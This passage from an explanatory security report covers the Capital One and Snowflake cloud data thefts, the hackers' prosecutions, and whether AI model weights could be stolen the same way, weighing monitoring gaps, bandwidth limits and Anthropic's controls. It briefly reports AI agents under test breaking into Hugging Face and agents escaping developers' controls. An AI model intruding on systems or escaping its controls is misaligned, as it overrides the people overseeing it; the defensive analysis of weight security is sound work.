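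The count is approximate. Cardiet (2026), in *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS*, a post for the security company Vectra AI, gives "more than a dozen" for all the Anodot customers involved, and some of them may have lost data from services other than Snowflake. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), a notice from an association through which retailers share security information, says that most of the thefts targeted Snowflake. Snowflake spoke of a small number of customers and repeated that nobody had compromised its own systems.

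By Cardiet's dates, the thieves moved quickly from copying data to extortion. Anodot reported that its connections to Snowflake and to Amazon's storage were failing on 4 April. By 11 April, ShinyHunters had named the games company Rockstar as a victim and given it until 14 April to pay. Part of the data appeared after the deadline. The headline of Benzinga's *Grand Theft Auto-Maker Rockstar Games Data Breach* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 80 million records, but that figure is the hackers' claim.

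In June, Antipov (2026) reported on a similar theft through Klue, a supplier of market research software, in *Один забытый токен Salesforce — и хакеры разом вскрыли десяток крупнейших компаний*. According to its Russian title, hackers broke into about ten large companies because of a single forgotten Salesforce token. Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium, which all sell security products, were among them.

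| Date | Supplier that lost tokens | Where the data was | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Salesloft (Drift) | Salesforce | Four named by IT Brew, with others |
| April 2026 | Anodot | Mostly Snowflake | More than a dozen, according to TechRadar |
| June 2026 | Klue | Salesforce | About ten, according to Antipov |

A case from this month may belong in the table. Waqas (2026), in *ASOS Hackers Hijack App Notifications, Claim Snowflake Data Breach*, reports that hackers took over the notifications in the app of ASOS, an online clothes shop, and claimed to have compromised its Snowflake instance. ASOS said that someone may have accessed customer details. The claim about Snowflake comes from the hackers, so it is too early to count this as another Snowflake theft or say how they got in.

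### Do mandatory settings work better?

The 2024 thefts are good evidence that MFA works when people use it. Mandiant found no MFA on any login that the group is known to have used. If a fifth of all Snowflake users had turned MFA on and it gave no protection, about 20 of every 100 logins the group used should have had it. The true share of users with MFA is unknown, but unless it was tiny, chance is unlikely to explain why none of those logins had it.

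Optional safeguards worked badly at both companies. A business that hasn't changed a password in four years is unlikely to look for an MFA setting, so the customers who most need the protection tend not to turn it on. Amazon's IMDSv2 had the same problem after 2019, because customers had to turn off the old version themselves.

It is too soon to measure what mandatory MFA has achieved. The thieves' move to tokens is weak evidence of success, because a password alone still opened many Snowflake accounts through programs other than the web interface when the Anodot thefts took place in April 2026. The thieves probably went after Anodot because one break-in gave them access to a dozen companies.

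Forcing a change on existing customers is disruptive, which helps explain why both providers started with new ones. If Snowflake had blocked passwords overnight in June 2024, it would have shut out the stolen logins but also broken thousands of dashboards and backups. That justifies a transition period, but not necessarily one of more than two years. Snowflake could have required MFA much earlier for administrators, who are few and can read the most data. It said on 7 June 2024 that it was planning stricter rules "especially for privileged Snowflake customer accounts", but its later schedule sets no earlier date for those accounts.

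The case for mandatory settings is therefore strong for people's passwords and for the metadata service, where most software can already use a safer method. Connected applications are harder to protect this way. Snowflake noted in December 2024 that its MFA rules don't affect users who log in through OAuth or with keys, so tokens like Anodot's will keep working after password-only logins end. A provider could still make stolen tokens less useful by default, for example by having each token expire after a few weeks or work only from the supplier's own IP addresses.

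## Who carried out the thefts, and what followed in court?

Paige Thompson worked alone and sold none of the data she copied. The 2024 group cooperated online to make money. American prosecutors have charged three of its suspected members, Connor Moucka in Canada, John Binns in Turkey and Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier who had been stationed in South Korea. By early October 2026, Thompson had twice received probation instead of prison, and Wagenius had been sentenced to almost six years. Moucka was awaiting sentencing, and Binns was still not in US custody.

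### What did Thompson want?

Thompson was unemployed when she began breaking into the accounts of Amazon's customers, more than two years after leaving the company. The court record contains evidence of at least three motives.

One of Thompson's motives was money. She mined cryptocurrency at her victims' expense and withdrew about $40,000 of it while awaiting trial. She also looked into ways to profit from the stolen data, including forums for trading credit cards, but Forrest and Sung agree that she never sold or distributed any of the data.

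Thompson also wanted attention. She bragged about having the data, encouraged others to break into weak accounts and blamed the companies for poor security. The third motive was despair. When Kat Valentine, the security professional Thompson had contacted on Twitter, asked why she was telling a stranger, Thompson replied that she didn't care whether it ended in jail or death.

Thompson later suggested that her crimes had done some good, because the companies had improved their security. Judge Forrest answered that Thompson could have pointed out the flaws without copying private data or mining cryptocurrency.

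### Did her old job at Amazon matter?

Her work on S3 probably saved her some time, but the theft didn't depend on it. She would have known how roles, buckets and permissions fit together, which would have helped her find her way around a stranger's storage quickly. She may also have been more likely than other people to think of looking there.

But none of her three commands required an employee's access. The storage commands are in Amazon's public documentation, and a researcher had demonstrated the attack on the metadata service in 2014. A competent programmer who had never worked at Amazon could have learned the method, probably within weeks.

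### The Snowflake group

Moucka, who was 26 when he pleaded guilty, comes from Kitchener, Ontario. His best-known nicknames were "Judische" and "Waifu". In September 2024, journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity, described Judische as a software engineer who had taken part in data breaches since at least 2020. He had also taken part in voice phishing, which means persuading employees over the phone to give up their logins.

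Binns, an American of the same age, already faced charges over a 2021 theft from the phone company T-Mobile that exposed the data of at least 76 million customers. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he has admitted his role in that theft and fled the United States after prosecutors charged him. The Snowflake charges against him are still allegations.

Wagenius called himself "Kiberphant0m" and was, according to Krebs on Security, a communications specialist in the army. *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) reports that he claimed to have hacked more than a dozen telecommunications companies. His crimes began in April 2023, when he was 18 or 19, a year before Mandiant's first date for the Snowflake thefts, so his case covers more than Snowflake. Help Net Security reports that he and his partners shared stolen logins in Telegram chats and got some of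 them with SSH Brute, a tool he had helped to write. SSH is a standard way to log in to a server remotely, and the tool presumably guessed passwords.

The group's main motive was money. The Record describes one case from May 2024 in which Wagenius demanded $500,000 from a company, then offered more than 250 gigabytes of data for sale on a criminal forum. He and his partners tried to extort at least $1 million in total. They also used some of the data for SIM swapping, a fraud in which a thief moves someone's phone number to his own SIM card to receive that person's login codes.

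Wagenius wanted status among criminal hackers as well as money, according to a prosecutor quoted in the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). When he published officials' call records in November 2024, the text of one post suggested he was also taking revenge for the recent arrest of another cybercriminal, most likely Moucka.

Wagenius also tried to sell stolen data to a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors later found that he had searched online for countries that don't extradite and for "can hacking be treason?"

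### What did the thefts cost the thieves?

The thieves needed little that an ordinary computer user couldn't download or rent.

| | Thompson | The Snowflake group |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | At least three, by the prosecutors' account |
| Software | Her own scanning script and standard storage commands | FROSTBITE, the database program DBeaver and Snowflake's own programs |
| Services | A VPN and Tor, which is free | VPNs, rented servers and old infostealer logs |
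| Time spent on the thefts | About a month, going by the dated charges | About seven weeks of copying, then months of extortion |
| Known income | About $40,000 in cryptocurrency that she withdrew | Over $2.5 million in ransoms |

A VPN subscription costs a few dollars a month, and a rented server can cost less than a restaurant meal. The group needed extra storage for terabytes of data, but it probably spent thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands.

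The thefts required more time than money. Three people working full time from mid-April to the end of October 2024 would have put in about 3,400 hours. The ransoms alone would have brought in more than $700 for each of those hours, though these three may not have worked full time.

### How did investigators identify them?

Thompson used Tor and a VPN to hide her IP address, but she revealed her identity by posting her commands under her full name and then writing to Valentine.

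Wagenius used various nicknames online, including Kiberphant0m, and told people that he was in the army and stationed in South Korea. The United States has about 28,500 troops there, so those two remarks greatly narrowed the pool of suspects. KrebsOnSecurity compared his chats under different names and reported on 26 November 2024 that Kiberphant0m was probably a soldier.

Federal agents arrested him less than a month later. In Krebs on Security's *U.S. Army Soldier Arrested in AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2024), a security researcher named Nixon called it the fastest American federal cyber case she had seen. In its statement, the FBI says it found him within weeks of his public threats but doesn't explain how. It may have had better evidence than his chats, perhaps from Moucka's devices.

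It is less clear how investigators identified Moucka. He talked to Krebs before his arrest, and Krebs had reported that Judische was in Ontario about a month before it. Moucka also threatened and harassed officials and security researchers who were helping to track him down. Canadian police were photographing him by 21 October 2024, nine days before they arrested him. The Justice Department thanks police or security services in Canada, Australia, Spain, Ukraine and Turkey, but doesn't say which clue connected the nickname to Moucka.

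Binns hardly hid, and in February 2023 he emailed Krebs a picture of a passport. AT&T said in July 2024 that a person had been apprehended. This was probably Binns, since police did not arrest Moucka or Wagenius until later that year. 404 Media's *Here's the Indictment Against the Alleged Snowflake and AT&T Hacker* reported that Binns had recently been in a Turkish prison, awaiting possible extradition.

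Boasting and carelessness therefore decided Thompson's case and probably sped up the search for Wagenius. Moucka's case may have depended more on ordinary police work.

### Thompson's trial and first sentence

Thompson faced ten charges. In June 2022 the jury convicted her on seven of them, one of wire fraud and six of computer fraud and abuse, and acquitted her of access-device fraud and aggravated identity theft. (The opinion lists a seventh computer charge but doesn't explain what became of it.)

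Identity theft carries a mandatory two years in prison, on top of any other term. Because she was acquitted of that charge, Judge Robert Lasnik was free to impose no further prison time.

American judges begin with the federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Judges must consider the range but may depart from it if they can justify it. Thompson had no significant record, but the financial damage raised her range. Everyone at her sentencing asked for less than the guidelines recommended.

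| Source | Time in prison | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, as Lasnik calculated them | 168–210 months | – |
| Prosecutors' request | 84 months | Five years of supervised release |
| Probation office's first proposal | 24 months | – |
| Probation office's alternative | Time served | Five years of probation, three of them at home |
| Defence request | Time served | Three years of supervised release |
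| Lasnik's sentence | Time served, about 100 days | Five years of probation, three of them in home detention |

Prosecutors asked for 84 months, exactly half the bottom of the range. They accepted that Thompson could have done more harm with the data and that, as a transgender woman, she would face particular risks in prison. But they wanted a long sentence because of the scale of the crime, her lack of remorse and the need to deter others. They also said she had broken the terms of her release by withdrawing the cryptocurrency, using computers for unauthorised purposes and lying about it.

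Lasnik called her crime "terrible" but thought she deserved less punishment than a thief who immediately tries to sell the data. He found that her actions had "tortured and tormented" her, and gave weight to her autism, past trauma and mental health. He worried about how prisons would treat her and didn't believe she would reoffend.

He admitted that some people might think 100 days in custody worth it for a chance at a couple of hundred million dollars. He said "What is justice here" was a really hard question.

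### Why did the appeals court overturn it?

The prosecutors appealed. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit set the sentence aside by two votes to one and told the district court to sentence Thompson again.

Forrest, writing for the majority, accepted that Lasnik could consider Thompson's history but thought he had let it outweigh nearly everything else. Her main objections were:

- **The seriousness of the crime.** Thompson had caused at least $40 million in damage, bragged about it and encouraged others to do the same. Forrest therefore rejected Lasnik's views that Thompson had not been malicious, had felt tormented and had done nothing "bad" before her arrest.
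- **Deterrence.** Hackers usually plan their crimes, so the prospect of prison might influence them. Forrest thought that probation would not deter skilled people who can steal on this scale from home.
- **The risk of another offence.** Lasnik had not discussed the withdrawn cryptocurrency or the unauthorised computer use.
- **Fairness to other defendants.** In 2022 the average sentence for federal theft, property damage and fraud was 23 months, and the median loss was $160,737. Thompson's victims lost about 250 times as much, but she served little more than three months.

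Judge Jennifer Sung argued in her dissent that the majority had replaced Lasnik's judgment with its own. An appeals court may overturn a sentence as unreasonable only if the sentencing judge abused his discretion, not merely because its members would have chosen a different sentence.

Sung also thought the majority had misread Lasnik. Lasnik had said that Thompson "was caught before she did anything bad, or anything good", and Sung took this to mean anything further with the stolen data. Thompson's messages to Valentine supported Lasnik's finding that she was in torment. Sung pointed out that Thompson's sentence came with 26 conditions, including computer monitoring and a lie detector test every three months. Prosecutors had produced their figures on other defendants only on appeal, so Lasnik never saw them.

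Sung's reading of the "anything bad" remark is more plausible, because Lasnik called the crime terrible and so is unlikely to have found that Thompson had done nothing wrong. The comparison with other defendants is also fairly weak, since most of them were not hackers. Forrest's best point is about Thompson's conduct on release, because Lasnik predicted that she would not reoffend but did not address recent evidence that she had broken the court's rules.

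### Probation again

In autumn 2025, Thompson received essentially the same sentence again, with $40.7 million in restitution. Forrest had written that a purely probationary sentence did not deter enough in this case, but the Ninth Circuit had not set a minimum term. It had told the district court to weigh all the factors again, and by the time the court did so, Thompson had lived under supervision for years.

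In 2022 Lasnik worried that a future government might remove protections for transgender prisoners. Forrest dismissed this as improper speculation, but by the time she wrote, a new administration had ordered changes to those protections. She acknowledged this in a footnote and allowed the district court to consider the new policy, as long as it also weighed everything else properly.

Thompson is unlikely to pay more than a small part of the restitution. At $1,000 a month, it would take her about 3,400 years.

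### The Snowflake group in court

Canadian police arrested Moucka on 30 October 2024, and Canada extradited him in July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026). He pleaded guilty in Seattle on 5 August 2026 to conspiracy, computer fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft.

He personally made at least $495,000. Infosecurity Magazine reports that all of it came from selling data, while The Hacker News includes ransoms as well, and the Justice Department's wording could mean either. The victim companies lost $9.5 million, about 19 times as much, not counting any losses to their customers.

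Moucka faces at least two years in prison for identity theft and up to 30 years on the other counts. The court set his sentencing for 27 October 2026, and no sentence has been reported yet.

Wagenius pleaded guilty in February 2025, according to Krebs on Security, in a case concerning the phone records he had published. That July he pleaded guilty in a second case, concerning the wider conspiracy. He faced up to 27 years in the second case alone, according to CyberScoop's *Former Army soldier pleads guilty to widespread attack spree*. On 25 September 2026 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 70 months and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution.

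Wagenius's sentence is far longer than Thompson's time in custody, although her theft from Capital One alone affected about 100 million people. Part of the difference is the two mandatory years for identity theft. He also published and sold data and demanded ransoms, while Thompson did none of these.

Binns was not in US custody when the court updated the case on 4 August 2026. KrebsOnSecurity's unnamed sources say Turkey has released him from prison and given him citizenship, and that Turkish law forbids extraditing citizens. If they are right, he may not face an American court unless he leaves Turkey.

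### The civil settlements

People whose data was stolen also sued the companies that had held it. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, more than twice its regulator's penalty but less than $2 for each American affected. AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two thefts, including $28 million for the Snowflake theft, or less than 30 cents per customer.

These averages cover everyone affected, but many people never file a claim, so those who do can receive much more. Capital One's settlement alone was nearly five times the damages that the court attributed to Thompson's crimes.

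### Do these cases deter anyone?

Several of the people involved knew they risked prosecution and carried on. Thompson asked in a chat, "how am I not in jail?" Binns already faced charges over T-Mobile when prosecutors allege he joined the Snowflake thefts. Prosecutors also say Kenneth Schuchman helped Wagenius with his extortion. Krebs reports that Schuchman had pleaded guilty in 2019 to running Satori, a network of hijacked devices.

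Moucka's arrest seems to have provoked Wagenius rather than frightened him, since Wagenius published the officials' records within days or weeks. If an accomplice's arrest didn't stop him, a stranger's sentence in another case probably wouldn't have either.

But these examples include only people whom deterrence failed to stop. Someone who found a list of stolen Snowflake passwords in 2025 and deleted it for fear of being jailed like Moucka would not appear in any court record, so the cases can't show how many people the fear of prison stops.

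Deterrence depends on the chance of arrest as well as the length of the sentence. If a thief believes he has a 5% chance of serving 70 months, his expected punishment is three and a half months. Doubling either the chance or the sentence would double the expected punishment, but criminologists generally find that offenders respond more to the likelihood of getting caught. The Justice Department says its specialist cyber unit has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020, or fewer than 30 a year. Americans reported over $20 billion in losses to cybercrime last year. Other prosecutors also bring such cases, and the losses include many kinds of fraud, but arrests are clearly rare compared with crimes.

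The known offenders may also be unusually careless. Suppose 100 people steal data from cloud platforms, and 20 of them boast about it. If the police catch half of the boasters and 5% of the others, they arrest 10 boasters and 4 quiet thieves. Boasters would then make up about 70% of those arrested, but only 20% of all the thieves.

A ransom demand also alerts the victim to the theft. Thieves who keep the data for their own use or pass it to a government may be more skilled and patient than Thompson or the Snowflake group, and they are much less likely to be indicted.

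## Could AI model weights be taken from a cloud the same way?

Model weights could probably be taken the same way if the developer protects them no better than the victims protected their customer records. Cloud storage handles a file of weights like any other file. A thief would have to move more data than Thompson did, and the copying would look more unusual, because few people need to send a model out of the company. But a thief who wanted to use the model would have no reason to tell anyone about the theft.

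### Where does a developer keep its weights?

A large model exists in many copies. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, some of which fail. The training program therefore regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint, often in object storage, and resumes from the latest one after a crash. When the model is finished, inference servers, which answer users' questions, each load the weights into memory or share a copy among several machines.

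RAND, an American research institute, interviewed more than 30 experts for a study of how to protect weights (RAND, 2024). The study covers five settings: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the public service, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model. The table shows where the copies might be in a typical cloud set-up.

| Copy | Who has to read it | What a thief with that identity could take |
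|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in object storage | The training program, and researchers who test or adjust the model | Every saved version that the identity can read |
| Finished model in object storage | Inference servers, and the program that sends new versions to them | The complete model |
| Memory and disks of inference servers | The program that runs the model, and the servers' administrators | One copy, or part of one if several machines share it |
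| Copy with a cloud partner that sells access to the model | The partner's own servers and administrators | The complete model, if the partner's controls fail |
| Backups and temporary copies | The backup program, or whoever made the copy | Often an older version |

Most readers of the weight files are machines. An engineer who wants the model to answer faster has to run it but doesn't need to download the files. Some of RAND's experts thought a developer had to cut the number of people with access to the low tens to keep the weights safe, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

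The last row of the table covers checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to delete. RAND warns about both. The security team may not know they exist. At Uber, attackers got user data from backups in a less secure part of the company's systems, and a forgotten checkpoint would be exposed in the same way.

### How long would the copying take?

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. That is about 67 times the 30 gigabytes that the FBI suspected Thompson of downloading. Developers can reduce the model to half a terabyte by storing each parameter in half a byte, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

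| Connection | Capital One's data, 30 GB | Model at two bytes per parameter, 2 TB | Model at half a byte, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 40 minutes | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 24 seconds | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

On the slowest of these connections, a thief would need about 44.5 hours to download the full model. The Snowflake group downloaded its data to rented servers, which often have much faster connections than a home. The group took terabytes of data, so a few criminals could carry out a theft of this size. Thieves also allegedly took about 4 terabytes from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Two such models would fit in 4 terabytes.

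RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, and size does rule out some methods. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, and many experts think that spying on a computer's electrical or radio emissions yields data too slowly to capture a whole model. But size doesn't stop someone who has valid credentials and a couple of days to copy the weights.

It also helps with detection only if the developer monitors weights leaving for outside addresses. Suppose a developer has 100 groups of inference servers, and each loads a new 2-terabyte version on the same day. Together they read 200 terabytes from storage, so a thief's copy adds only 1%. An alarm on total reads would miss it, as it would have missed Thompson's copying at a large bank. On most days, no weights normally leave for an outside address, so an alarm on those transfers would not have to distinguish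 the theft from the servers' routine reads.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about six months. The same limit would not have protected Santander's American staff, because their 12,786 records, at 300 bytes each, would have taken about half a minute to copy. Speed limits therefore protect weights far better than customer records, but RAND describes a "heated debate" about them, with some experts considering them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considering them ineffective and very disruptive.

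Limiting how much data each inference server can send out is useful against the theft of model weights, but a limit on the whole service would have to be too loose to stop it. A server that produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second sends out roughly 40 kilobytes a second, so leaking a model of about 2 terabytes at that speed would take more than a year and a half. A service with 1,000 such servers legitimately sends out that much data in about 14 hours.

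### What carries over from the two thefts?

Thompson's method would work on weights with little change. A developer's inference servers might share a role that can read the bucket with the finished model. An outsider who tricked one server into returning the role's temporary credentials could then copy the files from home, as Thompson did. RAND lists misconfiguration as one of 38 possible routes to a model's weights and gives the Capital One firewall as an example.

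The developer is worse off than Capital One in one respect, because the bank could have narrowed its firewall's permissions, while an inference server needs access to the weights. The server's cloud role is more like the login of a Snowflake analyst who legitimately queries the customer table. The developer has to protect that role in other ways, such as by making its credentials useless outside the developer's network.

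The Snowflake method could also work, because passwords can be stolen from researchers' laptops too. Cloud keys also leak by accident. RAND cites dozens of administrator keys to company and university AWS accounts that programmers had left in public software packages. Anyone who found one of those keys could have downloaded any model stored in the account.

### How do weights differ from customer records?

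The clearest difference is that companies regularly export customer records but AI developers rarely export weights. Most developers that keep their weights private sell the model's answers, though they may send a new version to a cloud partner a few times a year, on a date both companies know in advance. A rule that blocks every other transfer would annoy few people, whereas a similar rule at a bank could break hundreds of programs.

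A model is also stored as a small number of very large files, perhaps a few hundred in one or two buckets, compared with more than 700 buckets at Capital One. The developer has less to protect and can write stricter rules for it. But the thief also benefits, because he doesn't have to search thousands of tables for the valuable ones.

An interrupted theft of model weights is worth much less than a completed one. A thief with half of a customer table can sell those records, but a model missing half its layers produces nonsense, because it has to pass each question through all of them in turn. If the developer shuts the thief out after 22 of the 44 hours, it may lose very little. But stopping a theft halfway requires a fast response, and AT&T kept losing records for six days after it heard of the thief's claim. A thief who keeps his access can also come back for the remaining files.

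It is unclear how much of a model's weights an attacker would need for the copy to be useful. RAND raises the question of whether part of the weights would be enough when it discusses thieves who try to reconstruct a model from its answers, but leaves it open. Someone with 95% of a model and the skill to retrain the rest might end up with something valuable.

The thief also needs hardware to run the model. A stolen customer list opens on a laptop, but a 2-terabyte model would need about ten recent AI processors, assuming each has roughly 200 gigabytes of memory. Storing the model at half a byte per parameter would reduce that to three. A company or a government can easily rent or buy that many. Criminals may steal the computing power instead. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, some groups already break into companies' cloud servers and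 run their own AI models there at the victims' expense.

Once a thief has a stolen model running, the developer can't take it back. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), says that a stolen weight file gives its new owner "immediate, deployable capability". A developer that runs its own model can spot misuse and ban the account. It can't monitor someone who runs the model on their own hardware, and that person can remove the safety restrictions, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Stolen weights do lose value as better models appear, while a stolen Social Security number can remain useful for decades.

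### Would anyone notice a thief who kept quiet?

The first warnings of both thefts depended on a thief showing or describing the data to somebody. A government that wanted to run a stolen model in its own data centre, or a rival company that wanted to study it, would have no reason to do that, because it would not need a ransom or a buyer. Publicity could bring sanctions or a lawsuit and would prompt the developer to close the route the thief had used. A thief who kept quiet could return for the next version. Thompson's commands still worked almost four months after she first used them, even though she had posted them online.

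No one in the two cases behaved this way, so the claim that such a theft would stay hidden for longer is an inference. Mandiant's figures for 2025 give it some support. In 14% of cases the victim was told by the attacker, which a silent thief would not do. Other outsiders would probably alert fewer victims too, since some learn of a theft only when the data goes on sale.

However, a developer doesn't have to wait for the thief to talk to learn of the theft, because a large transfer of weights to an unknown address is much easier to recognise than an unusual query in a busy data warehouse. An employee of the rival company might also report the theft, an intelligence service might find the files, or the developer might notice that a competitor's model makes the same odd mistakes as its own.

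Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This suggests that the public cases are a poor guide to how often states steal. But the experts knew about these attacks, so somebody had noticed them, unless the experts' own governments had carried them out.

The reply shows that a developer could detect a theft even if the thief told no one about it. But Capital One could have detected Thompson too, and it learned of the theft only from an emailed tip. A developer can't count on a tip if the thief stays silent, so its own alarm has to work, and someone has to respond within the hours that the copying takes.

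### How capable were these thieves?

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC, by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers, and skilled groups on low-priority targets |
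| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Thompson fits between OC1 and OC2. She scanned millions of addresses for a particular weakness, which matches RAND's description of the random attacks in OC1. But she wrote her own tool and worked for about a month, which is closer to OC2. The Snowflake group had some features of OC3, since it had at least three members and extorted victims for months. But it used old passwords and cheap rented servers, so its methods and probable spending fit OC2 better.

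The victims' defences were weak by the same scale. RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level. The lowest level, meant to stop only OC1 attackers, already includes multi-factor authentication and least privilege. The Snowflake accounts didn't use multi-factor authentication, and Capital One's firewall role apparently had more permissions than it needed.

A developer with those two basics would therefore have stopped or limited these thefts, but it could still lose its weights to a more capable attacker. The other routes RAND lists include bribing an employee, placing a spy among the job applicants and breaking into the building. In 2024 RAND thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

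The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five classes unchanged but applies them to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 routes, and its experts rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible even for OC1. Those ratings don't cover weights directly. They still matter here because the two routes are the ones that the Snowflake group and Thompson used, and both depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the thief's skill. (A separate RAND report examines how the American government could get AI developers to meet security standards, drawing on rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.)

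### Which weights have leaked?

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, "and arguably two". It cites a language model from Meta that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither was a theft like Thompson's, since Meta had given its model to outside researchers and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had received a copy. Both leaks are better evidence of the risk of sharing copies with partners than of the risk of storing models in the cloud.

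Researchers have also extracted a small part of several OpenAI models through the company's ordinary public service. According to RAND, they recovered the models' embedding matrices, tables of numbers that connect words to the model's internal calculations. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it would be to extract a whole model, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

Some more recent incidents involved access to a model, though they sound like thefts of weights. In April 2026, outsiders gained use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which the company had described as too dangerous to release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports unauthorised access, apparently gained by guessing where the model was, although the title suggests that the model itself got out. Tom's Hardware adds that the outsiders used information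 from the Mercor breach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Criminals also sell stolen access to models. LB.ua reports that sellers offer other people's accounts for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and that some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The developer has no such way to block the use of stolen weights.

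The public record may be missing some thefts of model weights. Capital One and the Snowflake customers had to notify the people whose data they had lost, but weights don't belong to millions of customers who would have to be notified. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that no law in force requires public disclosure when AI agents escape their developers' controls, whereas California law requires it for data breaches. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents, and KQED notes that the other developers' silence doesn't mean they had none. The same caution applies to stolen weights, because a developer that discovered a theft might have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

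## Which of these safeguards do AI developers have?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has some version of every safeguard that was missing in the two thefts. It says these measures are not meant to stop a government that targets the company, or an employee who can already access the model weights. Nearly all the public detail about these safeguards comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest description of these safeguards. It covers the security rules, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic published a newer list in its August 2026 risk report. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts ten controls on model weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

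| Missing in 2019 or 2024 | What Anthropic says it has | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow roles | Least-privilege roles; research tools that don't need direct access to the weights | Roles in place, May 2025; tools planned, October 2024 |
| Strong login | Hardware security keys; hourly logins for privileged cloud identities | Keys in place, May 2025; both listed, August 2026 |
| Network limits | Privileged operations refused from unapproved locations | Listed, August 2026 |
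| Limits on outgoing volume | A limit on the speed at which data can leave | "Preliminary", May 2025; listed, August 2026 |
| Alerts | Central logs, automated alerts and decoys | In place, May 2025 |

The October 2024 plans, which Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page, were explicitly non-binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, makes a firmer promise. The July 2026 version says Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but that "specifics may change". Anthropic could therefore replace any single control in the table and still keep its promise.

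OpenAI described some similar controls in June 2024. It said that access to its stored research model weights required approval from more than one person, that the storage had a private network connection, and that its research machines could send data only to listed internet addresses. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 mostly recommends how strong security should be at each level of capability and says less about individual controls.

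Anthropic's login and network controls would probably have stopped both thefts, given the methods the thieves used. The Snowflake customers' passwords were stolen with infostealers, which can't copy a physical key. At Capital One, a rule limiting access to approved locations would have blocked Thompson's requests if it covered reading files.

Requiring a new login every hour would also limit how long a thief could use a stolen session. But an hour is long enough to copy a 2-terabyte model over a fast connection, so a developer also has to limit how fast data can leave its systems.

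### How does a bandwidth limit work?

Anthropic limits the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. If an unusual amount starts to leave, its security systems can block the traffic. In 2025, the company called this its most experimental control and didn't publish the speed it allows.

Suppose a developer sets the limit at 0.5 megabits per second, 1/200 of the speed of a 100-megabit home connection. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so sending it at that speed would take 32 million seconds, or about a year.

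| Data | Size | Time to copy at 0.5 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 370 days |
| Model at half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 93 days |
| Capital One's data | 30 gigabytes | 5.6 days |
| Records of Santander's American staff, at 300 bytes each | 3.8 megabytes | 1 minute |

A bank couldn't work with such a limit, because its backups and reports need to move far more data. A language model's answers take up so little space that a server producing 10,000 tokens a second, or about 0.32 megabits, would stay under the limit. The developer would have to allow somewhat more than that, because each answer also carries addressing and encryption data.

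A speed limit gives the developer more time to notice a theft, but doesn't stop one by itself. At 0.5 megabits per second, a thief could take about 32 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the larger model, in the six days AT&T took to respond. In Capital One's 117 days, the thief could take a third of the larger model or all of the smaller one.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected "over time" to lower its limits on outbound data enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the model weights before someone noticed. It doesn't claim to have reached this point. Setting limits had already helped in another way, because staff first had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

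### How could a thief get round the limit?

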